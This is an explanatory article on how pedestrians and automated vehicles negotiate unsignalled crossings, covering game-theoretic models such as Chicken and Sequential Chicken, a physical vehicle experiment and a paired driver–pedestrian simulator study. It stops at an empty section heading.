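# How pedestrians and automated vehicles respond to each other, and why traffic with many parties is hard to predict

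## What counts as an interaction between a pedestrian and an automated vehicle?

An automated vehicle drives itself, without a human steering or braking. In a city it shares the road with pedestrians, many of whom cross where no traffic light determines who goes first. Lee and Domeyer note in their *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, which reviews fifteen recent studies, that human drivers and pedestrians sort this out mainly by watching how the other moves. Traffic engineers, psychologists, sociologists and game theorists have studied how they do it. Roboticists have a newer and more practical interest, because an automated vehicle can be so cautious that it holds everyone up, or can move in a way nobody expects and cause a crash. Such vehicles are no longer rare. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reported a total of more than 200 million miles in *10 AI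 Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

### One crossing, half a second at a time

In a hypothetical example, an automated vehicle is travelling at 8 metres per second (about 29 kilometres an hour) on a one-way street with a single lane 3.5 metres wide, no signal and no zebra markings. Its sensors detect a person 36 metres ahead, standing at the kerb and facing the road. The vehicle's time to arrival, the time it would take to reach the crossing point at its present speed, is 4.5 seconds. The person may be about to cross or may be waiting for a friend, and the vehicle's software treats the two as equally likely.

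Half a second later, at 32 metres, the vehicle starts to brake gently, slowing by 1 metre per second each second. At 1.0 seconds the vehicle is moving slightly slower, and the person is still watching. At 1.5 seconds they lean forward and slide a foot towards the edge of the kerb, a move they can still reverse. By 2.0 seconds the software has detected the lean, raised its estimated probability of a crossing to four in five, and begun to brake twice as hard. The time to arrival, which had been falling, now holds at about 3.3 seconds. At 2.5 seconds, the person steps off the kerb with the vehicle 18 metres away. At an ordinary walking pace, they finish crossing two and a half seconds later.

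The pedestrian and the vehicle each perceive, infer, decide and move. These steps form a loop because each one's movement is the next thing the other perceives. A model can easily leave out this loop. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, which deals with drivers merging on motorways, criticises most existing models for letting one driver respond to the other without influencing them, and proposes modelling the pair as one joint system.

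In a doctoral thesis, Tzigieras (2025) found that pedestrians' belief that an approaching vehicle is stopping depends not only on its braking but also on its speed, its time to arrival and the earlier course of the manoeuvre. A model that used only observed movement matched average beliefs fairly well but did poorly when the vehicle held a constant speed. Tzigieras suggests that people rely on prior expectations while the vehicle is far away, including the expectation that it will do whatever benefits it most, and give more weight to visible deceleration as it gets closer. The cues that help a vehicle predict what a pedestrian will do also change during an encounter. In a virtual-reality experiment that Lee and Domeyer review, head movements were the main sign early in the encounter that a pedestrian meant to cross, and walking speed was the main sign later.

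The interaction continues after the pedestrian steps off the kerb. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (2026) criticises earlier work for stopping at the decision to cross, and instead models the whole crossing as a sequence of the pedestrian's small choices to speed up or slow down as the vehicle approaches.

Pedestrians and drivers don't always exchange cues. One study in Lee and Domeyer's review tracked movement, gaze and waving between human drivers and pedestrians in the United States, and found cues passing in both directions in 60 per cent of encounters. The exchange usually came at the start of the encounter, and later only one party was still giving cues. When both parties were moving, two-way exchanges were least common at zebra crossings and stop signs, presumably because the markings and signs had already largely settled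 who should go first.

### When two road users interact

Researchers who count interactions between pedestrians and automated vehicles, and engineers who test vehicles in them, need a rule for what qualifies. In *Defining interactions*, Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020) reviewed the literatures on safety, game theory, sociology and communication and found that researchers used the same words for different things. They propose starting from the *space-sharing conflict*, an observable situation from which one can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to occupy the same space at the same time soon. The parties then have to settle the *order of access*, meaning who passes through the contested space first, second and so on. Game theorists usually attach payoffs, the numbers for how good or bad an outcome is for each party, to this order. An *interaction* is a situation in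 which at least two road users each adapt to the same space-sharing conflict.

A road user adapts, in the sense used here, if their behaviour would have been different, or would not have happened at all, without the conflict. The vehicle above would not have braked on an empty street, and the person would simply have walked if no vehicle had been coming, so both adapted and they interacted. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review that adopts the definition, splits it into three conditions: there are two or more parties, they influence each other, and they have a potential conflict over space and time. Two drivers on different arms of a signalised junction normally do not meet the second condition, because each goes or waits according to the light, whatever the other does.

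Markkula and colleagues themselves raise a hard case. A pedestrian waits for a car to pass, and the driver goes by without changing speed or noticeably glancing at the pedestrian. Only the pedestrian adapted, so by the definition this was not an interaction. But if the driver had seen the pedestrian early on and then deliberately looked away to show that they would not yield, keeping the same speed would be part of a strategy, and the same events would count as an interaction.

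Better measurement only partly helps with this. Johnsson and Laureshyn (2022), in *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts*, in effect tested whether a road user's behaviour would have been different without the other party. They collected the paths of road users who had met nobody on a conflicting course, then compared each new path with that reference set, moment by moment. The method judges that a road user has started to react when no similar unhindered path remains. They tuned it on cyclists and turning motor vehicles at junctions in Denmark and the Netherlands. The best settings treated two paths as similar if they were on average within 0.75 metres of each other over the last 1.67 seconds, and with those settings the computed moment of reaction agreed closely with the judgement of four human observers. The method fails when a road user is already reacting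 to somebody else on arrival, which in a busy street is most of the time. It also cannot distinguish a driver who ignores a pedestrian on purpose from one who never noticed, because both leave the same path. Separating them takes other evidence, such as eye movements.

An automated vehicle is harder for a bystander to read than a human driver, because its sensors do not visibly turn towards what they detect. Its developers can read it more easily because, unlike with a human driver, they can in principle rerun the planning software on the same recording with the pedestrian deleted and see whether the vehicle would have driven differently.

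How researchers define an interaction affects what they count. Madigan, Nordhoff, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*, analysed 22 hours of video from trials of automated vehicles in La Rochelle and Trikala. They counted any situation in which someone entered the vehicle's path within 5 metres or changed their own movement because of it. This includes a pedestrian walking around a vehicle that does not respond, which the 2020 definition excludes. Totals based on the two definitions are therefore not comparable. The 2020 definition seems better for studying how each party responds to the other, but one-sided adaptation is still worth recording, because a vehicle that everybody else has to walk around is also a problem.

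### Whose view decides

The word "inferred" in the definition of a space-sharing conflict means that whether a situation counts as one depends on the observer. Markkula and colleagues give the example of a driver who sees a pedestrian approaching the road while looking at their phone. To the driver, this is an obvious conflict. The pedestrian has not seen the car, so they are not aware of any conflict. A researcher on the pavement who thinks the pedestrian may have noticed the car and plans to stop would call it a potential conflict. The conflict also ends at different times for different observers, because it ends for each of them when they no longer believe that the driver and pedestrian intend to use the same space at the same time.

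Markkula and colleagues argue that this apparent defect in the definition is a strength, since road users can't see each other's intentions either and must act on what they can see. The driver has to deal with the pedestrian on the phone whether or not the pedestrian thinks they are interacting. The argument is convincing for modelling behaviour but less so for annotating video, where two people may label the same clip differently. Johnsson and Laureshyn cite older research that offers some reassurance, in which human observers mostly agreed on which traffic situations were dangerous and how to rank them, although danger is easier to spot than mutual adaptation.

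Safety researchers already had the concept of a *traffic conflict*, defined in 1977 as a situation in which a collision is imminent if road users' movements remain unchanged. The crossing described above never met this definition. While the person stood at the kerb, unchanged movement would have left them there. When they stepped off, they needed 2.5 seconds to clear the lane, and the vehicle at its current speed was 3.3 seconds away. A study that logged only traffic conflicts would have recorded nothing, although each party had changed its behaviour because of the other. Had the vehicle kept its original speed and the person stepped off at the same moment, it would have been 2 seconds away and the two would have been on a collision course. Conversely, a car heading for a red light may be on a collision course with crossing traffic, but an observer who expects it to stop sees no space-sharing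 conflict.

The older concept also requires more interpretation than it appears to. Its usual measure is time-to-collision, the time left before two road users collide if they carry on as they are, and someone has to decide what carrying on would have meant. The classic form assumes that both keep their speed and heading, but Johnsson and Laureshyn point out that studies have repeatedly shown this assumption to fail, for instance where people slow for a bend or a light.

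Applying the newer definition in experiments requires further choices. *Operationalizing Dyadic Urban Traffic Interaction Studies* (2025), a guide to designing controlled studies based on the 2020 framework, divides scenes with many parties into pairs, on the assumption that road users basically deal with one other road user at a time, starting with the most pressing threat. This keeps an experiment manageable, but interactions on real streets may not divide so neatly into pairs.

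### What a single movement can do

Markkula and colleagues also classify how road users behave in these situations. Road users need to move and to perceive, and through their actions they can do either, signal something about it to others, or ask others to do it.

| | Achieving | Signalling | Requesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Walking, braking, standing still | Slowing early, so that others can see one will yield | Waving someone ahead |
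| Perception | Turning one's head; edging out for a better view | Visibly looking at an approaching car | Seeking eye contact |

A seventh type, showing appreciation, covers both a raised hand of thanks and rude gestures. In *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area*, Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues (2025) found that drivers gestured to settle who had the right of way, while pedestrians gestured to express gratitude.

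One act often does several of these things at once. The lean at the kerb both begins a movement and signals it. A driver's wave that requests "you go" also signals "I will wait", and Markkula and colleagues found no case of a road user purely requesting in the studies they reviewed. A road user can also signal without intending to. If a vehicle brakes for a pothole just as someone reaches the kerb, that person may well take the braking as an offer to let them cross. Failing to act can have an effect too. In *Road user interactions in a shared space setting*, Uttley, Lee and colleagues observed 66 encounters between pedestrians and drivers in a British car park and found that pedestrians created the most uncertainty when they did not look towards the driver.

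The same scheme clearly defines implicit and explicit communication, two terms that researchers had used loosely. An act of communication is implicit if it also changes one's own movement or perception, as early braking does, and explicit if it only communicates, like sounding a horn, making a hand gesture or lighting a display on the outside of a vehicle.

### From perception to control

Engineers usually divide the vehicle's side of the loop into four successive tasks. Perception uses sensor readings to describe the current scene. Prediction forecasts how that scene will develop, including where the person at the kerb will be in the next few seconds. Planning sets the vehicle's path and speed, and control converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands. AI Engineer (2025), summarising a talk on Waymo's system, describes the first three tasks similarly.

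Separate programs need not do these jobs. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design, in which one trained network goes from camera images to driving. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the common belief that Waymo still relies on hand-written rules greatly exaggerates the difference between the two companies. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single component of its main model that both predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the vehicle. The model still produces explicit objects, such as a pedestrian at a given position, so that a separate onboard layer can check each proposed trajectory. Waymo says it tests trajectories against physical limits and traffic law in this layer because decisions inside a pure end-to-end system are hard to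 understand. Neither account specifies whether the forecast for a pedestrian changes with the trajectory the vehicle is considering, which is the detail that matters most if the pedestrian is reacting to the vehicle.

A *belief* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to things it cannot observe, such as whether the person at the kerb means to cross. A *policy* is a rule for choosing what to do based on what the agent perceives, often using a belief that sums up everything it has perceived so far.

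In the crossing above, the software began with a belief of 0.5 that the person would cross. Suppose that people about to cross lean forward in a given half-second with probability 0.6, and people who mean to stay put do so with probability 0.15. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief after a lean:

0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.8

A simple policy might keep the vehicle's speed constant while the belief is below 0.3, slow gently between 0.3 and 0.7, and brake to give way above 0.7. This policy would produce the gentle slowing at half a second and the firmer braking at two seconds.

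In *A POMDP Treatment of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, Hsu, Gopalswamy and colleagues model the interaction as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for choosing a sequence of actions when part of the situation, in this case intent, is hidden. They look for policies that handle uncertainty about who has priority and also produce movements that show the pedestrian some of the vehicle's intent.

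## How can a single crossing be written as a game?

In the crossing described above, the vehicle's software estimated the chance that the person at the kerb meant to cross, and braked according to that estimate. Often, though, the person hasn't yet formed an intention for the software to estimate. They may be waiting to see whether the vehicle slows down, so a vehicle that slows for anyone who might cross helps cause the crossing its software predicted. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is a way to work out both decisions together.

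A *player* in a game is anyone whose choice affects the result, which here means the pedestrian and the vehicle. Each player has a set of possible actions and a payoff for every combination of the two players' actions. The vehicle's designers choose its payoffs.

The game of Chicken is a natural starting point for a crossing without signals. In it, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Each wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, both may die. At a crossing, the pedestrian and the vehicle can each yield or keep going.

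### Chicken, priced in seconds

To write a crossing as a game, a modeller has to compare a short wait with a collision. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, measure both in time. They ask how many seconds a person would give up to avoid a bad event, so the model needs no separate unit for harm.

In this invented example, a player who yields loses 4 seconds, whatever the other does. A player who goes loses nothing if the other yields. If both go, they collide, and each loses the equivalent of 100 seconds. Each cell of the table gives the pedestrian's loss first and the vehicle's second.

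| | Vehicle yields | Vehicle goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian yields | 4, 4 | 4, 0 |
| Pedestrian goes | 0, 4 | 100, 100 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Suppose the pedestrian goes and the vehicle yields. If the pedestrian switched to yielding, they would lose 4 seconds, and if the vehicle switched to going, its loss would rise from 4 to 100. So this is an equilibrium, and so is the vehicle going while the pedestrian yields. If both yield, they are not in equilibrium, because either player would save 4 seconds by going instead.

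These two equilibria are *pure*, meaning that each player picks one action with certainty. They describe crossings where it is clear who goes first, but they don't explain how two strangers would settle on one. The game also has a third equilibrium, in which each player uses a *mixed strategy*, choosing among the actions with fixed probabilities.

To find it, let q be the probability that the vehicle goes. A pedestrian who yields pays 4 seconds, and one who goes pays 100 × q on average. If one of these were cheaper, the pedestrian would always choose it, so they will mix only if the two are equal:

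100 × q = 4, so q = 4/100

The game is symmetric, so the pedestrian also goes with probability 4/100. Both yield in 92.16 per cent of encounters (0.96 × 0.96), exactly one goes in 7.68 per cent, and both go in 0.16 per cent, or one in 625.

This is a poor result for both players. Each loses 4 seconds on average, the same as if they always yielded, and in most encounters both wait for each other. In the pure equilibria, only one player loses 4 seconds and nobody collides.

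The game theorist John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that a mixed equilibrium can also describe players who each make a definite choice but have slightly different payoffs that the others can't see. Pedestrians therefore don't have to choose at random for the model to apply. A pedestrian in a hurry goes and one with time to spare waits, but their choices look random to the vehicle because it can't tell how much of a hurry they are in.

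By the same arithmetic, the pedestrian gains by going whenever the vehicle goes less than 4 per cent of the time. In general, this threshold is the loss from yielding divided by the loss from a crash. If the pedestrian counted a crash as a loss of a million seconds, a little under twelve days, the threshold would fall to four in a million, and in the mixed equilibrium of two such players, both would go at once 16 times in a trillion. But if the vehicle never goes, the pedestrian gains by going, however large a loss they assign to a crash.

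### Which equilibrium?

With three equilibria, the model still doesn't predict who goes first, but an outside signal can settle it. Suppose a traffic light shows one player green and the other red, and each player gets green half the time. A player with a green light can expect the other to yield, so going is best, and a player with a red light can expect the other to go, so yielding is best. Neither gains by disobeying, so they don't collide, and each loses 2 seconds on average instead of 4. Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 as the *correlated equilibrium*. A priority rule that everybody knows can also settle who goes first.

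Without such a signal, a vehicle's controller must still select an equilibrium in real time, with no history of this particular pedestrian. Economists, by contrast, can observe many encounters and ask which equilibrium fits them. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) proposes a selection rule called meta-strategy convergence. According to *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction* (Camara, Cosar and colleagues), the rule discards dominated equilibria and, where possible, asymmetric ones, and gives each player an equal blend of the strategies in those that remain. It then improves the blend by *fictitious play*, in which each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the other's average behaviour so far, until the strategies stop changing. The claim is that two rational players would reach the same answer without communicating. In the symmetric example, the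 players are interchangeable, so the rule discards both pure equilibria and keeps the mixed one.

This choice matters a great deal when the players are unequal, as a pedestrian and a car are. Suppose the pedestrian's loss from a crash rises to 1,000 seconds while the vehicle's stays at 100. In the mixed equilibrium, the vehicle now goes with probability 4/1,000, because that makes the pedestrian indifferent, while the pedestrian still goes with probability 4/100. The pedestrian has more to lose but goes ten times as often as the vehicle, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

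Published accounts of the larger model give the more intuitive answer but differ on the details. According to *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022), a review of this line of research, the weaker player yields more often, whereas Soni and Fox say the stronger player yields less often and the pedestrian's probabilities don't change. The rule for selecting an equilibrium can explain the direction of the effect. If fictitious play starts from an equal blend of all three equilibria in the unequal example, both players yield at first, going becomes the better choice for the vehicle first, and the pair settles on the equilibrium in which the vehicle goes. The prediction that cars dominate pedestrians therefore comes partly from the selection rule, and a modeller who preferred the mixed equilibrium would predict the reverse from the same payoffs.

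### Sequential Chicken

A single decision is also not enough to describe the crossing, because the person at the kerb and the vehicle adjusted to each other several times in two and a half seconds. Fox and colleagues introduced *Sequential Chicken*, a model that turns the approach into a series of small games.

The two paths cross at a right angle, and the model divides each path into squares, numbered by their distance from the crossing point. On each turn, both players simultaneously choose to move slow (one square) or fast (two squares). They can't steer or stop completely, and they can communicate only through their visible movement. In the version that Soni and Fox use, the crash zone consists of squares 0 and 1 on each path, and both players receive the crash penalty if they are in it at the same time. The zone has to be two squares long because a player moving fast could jump over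 a single square and pass through the other player.

Write v(y, x) for the pair of payoffs that the players can expect when the vehicle is y squares away, the pedestrian is x squares away, and both play their equilibrium strategies from there on. The two speeds give four possible next positions, and v(y, x) is the equilibrium value of the game with these entries:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
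|---|---|---|
| Vehicle slow | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| Vehicle fast | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

The equation defines each position's value in terms of the values of positions closer to the crossing point. Because neither player can stop, every sequence of turns ends with both players past the crossing or with a crash, so a computer can start from those final positions and work outwards.

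If both players start equally far away, the conflict lasts as long as they keep choosing the same speed. Once one goes slow while the other goes fast, the faster player is ahead and both know who will pass first. Soni and Fox describe both as moving fast from then on, but if the lead is only one square, the player behind sometimes has to take one more slow turn to stay out of the crash zone.

Ignoring the penalty for delay, we can calculate from the model's rules how often two players collide if they start equally far away. From two squares away, either speed takes a player into the crash zone, so a collision is certain. From three squares away, they avoid a collision only by choosing different speeds, because if both go slow they end up two squares away, and if both go fast they enter the zone. Each therefore goes fast with probability 1/2, and they collide half the time.

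Suppose both players are four squares away, and let f be the probability that the other player goes fast. A player who goes slow can collide only if the other also goes slow. Both are then three squares away, where the chance of a collision is 1/2, so the risk of going slow is (1 − f) × 1/2. A player who goes fast can collide only if the other also goes fast. Both are then two squares away, where a collision is certain, so the risk of going fast is f. The two risks are equal when f = 1/3, and each is then 1/3. The same steps give the remaining values.

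| Squares away | Chance that each player goes fast | Chance of collision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | makes no difference | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| 6 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

If p(n) is the chance of collision from n squares away, the rule behind the table is

1/p(n) = 1/p(n−1) + 1/p(n−2)

The denominators are the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. From twelve squares, the chance of a collision is 1/144. A longer approach gives the players more turns to choose differently, so the risk shrinks quickly, but it never reaches zero. Fox and colleagues found that in the full model, too, the best strategies for both players must leave some chance of a collision as long as position is their only signal. They took this as a reason to look for other signals.

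Penalising delay makes yielding less attractive. If the penalty is half a second for every slow turn and 100 seconds for a crash, the chance of collision from six squares stays at 12.5 per cent, because the crash penalty is so much larger that the players behave almost as before. If the crash penalty is only 3 seconds, each player goes fast about 73 per cent of the time from six squares, up from 37.5 per cent, and the chance of collision rises to about 23 per cent. Delay matters more at long range. Far from the crossing, both players almost always go fast, since they will have time to yield later and the other may yield first. Soni and Fox explain that as the players approach, each one's probability of yielding rises steadily towards one half.

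### The game with a real vehicle

Researchers can look for this rising curve in people. Soni and Fox had 27 volunteers each make 20 crossings in front of a vehicle whose software was playing Sequential Chicken. They describe it as the first such test with a physical automated vehicle. The vehicle was OpenPodcar2, a converted mobility scooter that can carry a passenger at up to 15 kilometres an hour (Soni, Waltham and colleagues, 2026, *OpenPodcar2*). In the experiment it went no faster than 0.2 metres per second, about a twentieth of that speed.

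A depth camera on the front of the vehicle tracked the pedestrian. Every half second, the software extended the pedestrian's path in a straight line, found where it met the vehicle's path, and calculated when each would get there at full speed. If one would be clear before the other arrived, the vehicle carried on. If not, the software looked up the equilibrium strategy for the current squares and chose "fast" or "slow" (half speed) at random, using the probabilities in that strategy. The researchers had computed the strategies in advance, with a crash cost of 100 seconds.

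The vehicle's ordinary safety software would have kept it from playing the game by stopping or steering around the pedestrian. The researchers therefore removed pedestrians from the images that this software used, and a person sat in the vehicle holding a handle that cut the power when released.

To match the slow vehicle, the volunteers had to walk with one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them to between a quarter and a third of normal walking speed. They were told in printed instructions that the vehicle would change speed to let them pass or to try to pass first. If the person on board had to stop the vehicle for safety, the volunteer would count as "dead" and the crossing as failed. The volunteers had a reason to hurry because they could leave once they had finished a fixed number of crossings.

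Of the 5,773 recorded data points, 572 were conflict states, in which the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to arrive together and a game was under way. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57 per cent of these and the vehicle in 43 per cent. These shares are weak evidence of who would go first on a street, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after each crossing that the pedestrian won and further back after each one that the pedestrian lost. The experimenter did this to create as many close contests as possible, which pushes the result towards an even split.

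The shape of the curve is more informative. The probability that a pedestrian had yielded by a given distance rose from around zero at 4 metres to almost one near the crossing point, in the S-shape that the model predicts. The model fit best with a crash cost of 3 seconds. It failed below 1 metre, where it predicts that pedestrians who are still in the game will yield about half the time. Almost all of them yielded, although few got that far. Soni and Fox fitted no rival model, so the result shows that the game is compatible with how these people walked, but not whether they were reasoning strategically or just becoming more careful as the vehicle got nearer.

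The value of 3 seconds is too low to reflect how people really regard being run over, and the setting partly explains it. A vehicle moving at 0.2 metres per second is unlikely to hurt anyone, and the volunteers knew that someone was ready to stop it. Three of the crossings ended in emergency stops, and the volunteers involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the person with the handle and would otherwise have been less aggressive.

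Soni and Fox also offer an explanation based on personal space. The model charges its penalty whenever both players are in the crash zone, whether or not they touch. Pedestrians find it unpleasant when a vehicle comes too close, and this happens far more often than a collision, so the fitted 3 seconds may reflect that discomfort. They suggest that this could also explain why people in the last metre nearly always yielded, startled by a vehicle that was already too close. The idea is also appealing in practice, because a milder penalty could replace the collisions that the model otherwise relies on, which the 2022 review calls an unethical way to make progress through a crowd.

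The experiment can't separate discomfort from trust in the operator, since both were present in every crossing. Earlier results suggest that the setting matters a lot. Camara and colleagues had nine pairs of people walk towards each other on a floor grid, choosing each move with a hidden card marked 1 or 2. In the best-fitting model, a collision was only as bad as two-thirds of a turn's delay, or a little over a second. The 2022 review reports an equivalent delay of about 3 seconds for pairs tracked by laser scanner, and a nearly infinite one for people facing a car in virtual reality. The lab walkers had little reason to fear each other, while the people wearing headsets could see themselves being hit.

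Another problem with reading the 3 seconds as anybody's real preference is that the fit assumes a crash counts for the same number of seconds for both players, and that they are in equilibrium with each other. The vehicle actually used 100 seconds, a mismatch Soni and Fox acknowledge. By the recursion above, again with half a second per slow turn, a pedestrian who put a crash at 3 seconds and knew how a 100-second vehicle behaves would never slow down from a symmetric start. The vehicle yields often enough that going is the better choice every time. The volunteers, however, often yielded. Perhaps they had not worked out how the vehicle behaved, or they cared about more than the fitted number captures. The experiment could not settle whether people play equilibria at all.

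### Who moves first

Sequential Chicken is called "sequential" because it is a series of games. In each game, both players choose at the same time, without seeing the other's choice. In a *leader-follower game*, which economists call a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. The leader chooses with that response in mind. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) describes this kind of game for pairs of cars.

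One solves such a game backwards. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, but the pedestrian leads. If the pedestrian goes, the vehicle loses 4 seconds by yielding or 100 by crashing, so it yields. If the pedestrian yields, the vehicle loses nothing by going, so it goes. The pedestrian therefore loses 0 seconds by going and 4 by yielding, and goes. There is no mixing and no chance of a collision. If the vehicle leads, it goes first for the same reason. The payoffs haven't changed, so the whole advantage comes from moving first.

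This advantage can outweigh a traffic rule. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) describes Bjørnskau's model of a cyclist at a Norwegian zebra crossing. The cyclist first chooses whether to yield, get off and walk, or ride across, and the driver then chooses whether to yield or drive on. Under the rules the paper describes, only a cyclist who walks is entitled to cross. Yet in the only equilibrium that survives backward induction, which works back from the driver's choice, the cyclist rides and the driver yields.

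Michieli and Badia build a similar game for an unmarked pedestrian crossing. The pedestrian decides whether to step out, and the car then brakes or continues. They derive the payoffs from the situation instead of using fixed numbers. They begin by comparing the time the car needs to arrive with the time the pedestrian needs to cross, about 2.7 seconds for a lane 3.75 metres wide. Other models give the players more choices. One described in *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) lets the pedestrian continue, slow down or change direction, while the car can only continue or slow down.

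A leader-follower model depends on choosing the right leader. The 2019 model of uncontrolled intersections treats the car that arrives earlier as the leader, in keeping with the usual right of way. When a pedestrian is waiting at a kerb, it is less clear who leads. A first move has to be visible and hard to reverse, or the other player has no reason to treat it as settled. Stepping into the road meets both conditions, but leaning forward beforehand does not. A vehicle that is too close to stop is also committed, whether or not its designers intended this.

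Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, compared the two kinds of play with cars meeting at an intersection, first in simulation and then with tenth-scale vehicles. When two simulated cars started level and from rest and played simultaneously, both yielded, which avoided a collision but did not settle who should go first. A small difference in starting speed was enough to settle the order, and so was naming one car the leader, although a leader would still yield if the predicted risk of collision became large enough. When both cars were made leaders, one of them gave way in the simulation, but the roles alone do not guarantee this. In the table of costs above, two players who each believe they lead will both go.

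Both cars yielded, even though mutual yielding isn't an equilibrium in Chicken. The likely reason is that each controller planned only 1.5 seconds ahead. Waiting carries little penalty over so short a time, and the calculation leaves out the stand-off that follows.

Real traffic seems to contain both simultaneous and sequential play. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, examined nearly 12,000 encounters between vehicles in six collections of recorded traffic and noted when each vehicle first departed from its expected speed. Among vehicles on conflicting paths in one of the collections, both did so within 0.4 seconds of each other in 44 per cent of cases, and one did so after the other in 49 per cent. When there was an order, it more often stayed the same than switched back and forth, which fits persistent leader and follower roles.

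These figures cover only vehicles, and timing is an imperfect guide to the structure of a game. In game theory, play is simultaneous if neither player knows the other's move when choosing, even if one acts half a second earlier. Li and colleagues also found that a change by one vehicle did not always lead to a measurable response from the other. Their conclusion that different encounters should be modelled as different games still seems right. When a pedestrian and a vehicle reach a crossing at the same moment, play is close to simultaneous, and once the pedestrian has stepped out, the vehicle is a follower.

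### From squares to continuous motion

Road users don't move in squares at two speeds. A continuous *dynamic game* keeps their actual positions and speeds, and each player chooses a whole course of acceleration and steering. Let s(t) stand for the positions and speeds of both players at time t, and a(t) and b(t) for their controls. Physics gives the next state,

s(t+1) = F(s(t), a(t), b(t))

and each player tries to minimise their own total cost along the way, typically made up of lost time, harsh braking and closeness to the other. At a Nash equilibrium neither can lower their own total by changing only their own controls. This is the same definition as before, with a trajectory, or a policy for choosing controls, in place of "go" and "yield".

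A pedestrian and a vehicle at a crossing both want to avoid a collision, so their interests partly coincide. A *general-sum* game allows for this. In a *zero-sum* game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so the vehicle has to assume that everybody around it is trying to cause a crash. *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game* points out that this makes for extremely conservative driving, and uses a general-sum game instead. To keep some caution, the vehicle plans as though the others might act antagonistically for a limited time before they cooperate.

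Unlike a choice between two speeds, a continuous game can describe the gentle early braking that mattered so much in the example crossing, but it is harder to solve. A computer can work through every position in a small grid and find all the equilibria of each 2 × 2 game, including the mixed ones. Solvers for continuous games usually improve an initial guess until neither player can gain by a small change, which yields one equilibrium near that guess. If the guess has the pedestrian passing first, the solution probably will too, so the initial guess largely determines who goes first.

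One difficulty with squares is choosing their size. Camara, Cosar and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles*, let people walk naturally and afterwards cut their tracks into steps of about 0.1 metres and turns of 0.09 seconds, counting anything above 1 metre per second as fast. Soni and Fox chose their sizes by hand. They note that making the squares ever smaller would remove the game, because with exact positions one player is always slightly closer to the crossing point and should go first. People play because they can't judge such small differences, so the size of a square partly represents what they can perceive.

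The ban on stopping is a more serious restriction for a street, because real vehicles do stop for pedestrians, and pedestrians spend much of their time at a kerb standing still. *Evaluating pedestrian interaction preferences with a game theoretic autonomous vehicle* (Camara, Dickinson and Fox, 2021) used a virtual car that could slow down for a pedestrian but never stop, because if both players could stand still, they might wait for ever and the recursion would have no end to start from. A planner can avoid some of these problems by using a small discrete game to decide who should go first and a continuous one to decide how to brake or accelerate.

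## Do people at a crossing behave as game theory predicts, and what does a better model need?

The physical test of Sequential Chicken did not settle whether pedestrians play equilibrium strategies at all, partly because Soni and Fox fitted no competing model to the same crossings. Researchers at the University of Leeds have since compared several models on one set of crossings, in an experiment where human drivers and pedestrians could react to each other.

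### The paired experiment in Leeds

Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Who goes first?*, connected two simulators so that a driver and a pedestrian could meet in the same virtual street. The driver sat in a Jaguar cab inside a projection dome on a moving platform. The pedestrian walked around a separate 9-by-4-metre room with the street projected onto its walls and floor. The driver saw the pedestrian as a cluster of pink spheres, which followed 14 markers on the pedestrian's body. Thirty-two pairs took part, and the members of each pair never met in person.

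In each trial, the pedestrian waited behind a bus stop and stepped up to the kerb on hearing a tone, which the driver couldn't hear. The tone sounded when the car was 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 seconds from the crossing point. Reaching the kerb took about a second, which is presumably why the reported gaps start at 2 seconds. Half of the trials had a zebra crossing and half had no markings. Each pair did every combination of gap and crossing type four times, for 40 trials per pair and 1,280 in all. The researchers asked both people to imagine that they were late for an important meeting but also wanted to stay safe, and reminded drivers that pedestrians have priority at a zebra crossing.

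In this study the driver could respond to the pedestrian, whereas in most virtual-reality studies of crossing the car follows a script whatever the pedestrian does. The researchers also set the gap themselves, so their measure of its effect couldn't be skewed by, say, bolder pedestrians choosing shorter gaps.

At the zebra crossing, who went first varied between pairs when the gap was 2 or 3 seconds, but the pedestrian went first at every longer gap. Nine of the 32 pedestrians went first at the zebra every time. Without the zebra, only three pedestrians ever went first at 2 seconds and seven at 3 seconds, and three never went first at any gap. All participants also answered questionnaires on thrill-seeking and on concern for other people's outcomes. At unmarked crossings, these traits predicted who would go first less well than the car's movement did.

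### Five models of the same crossings

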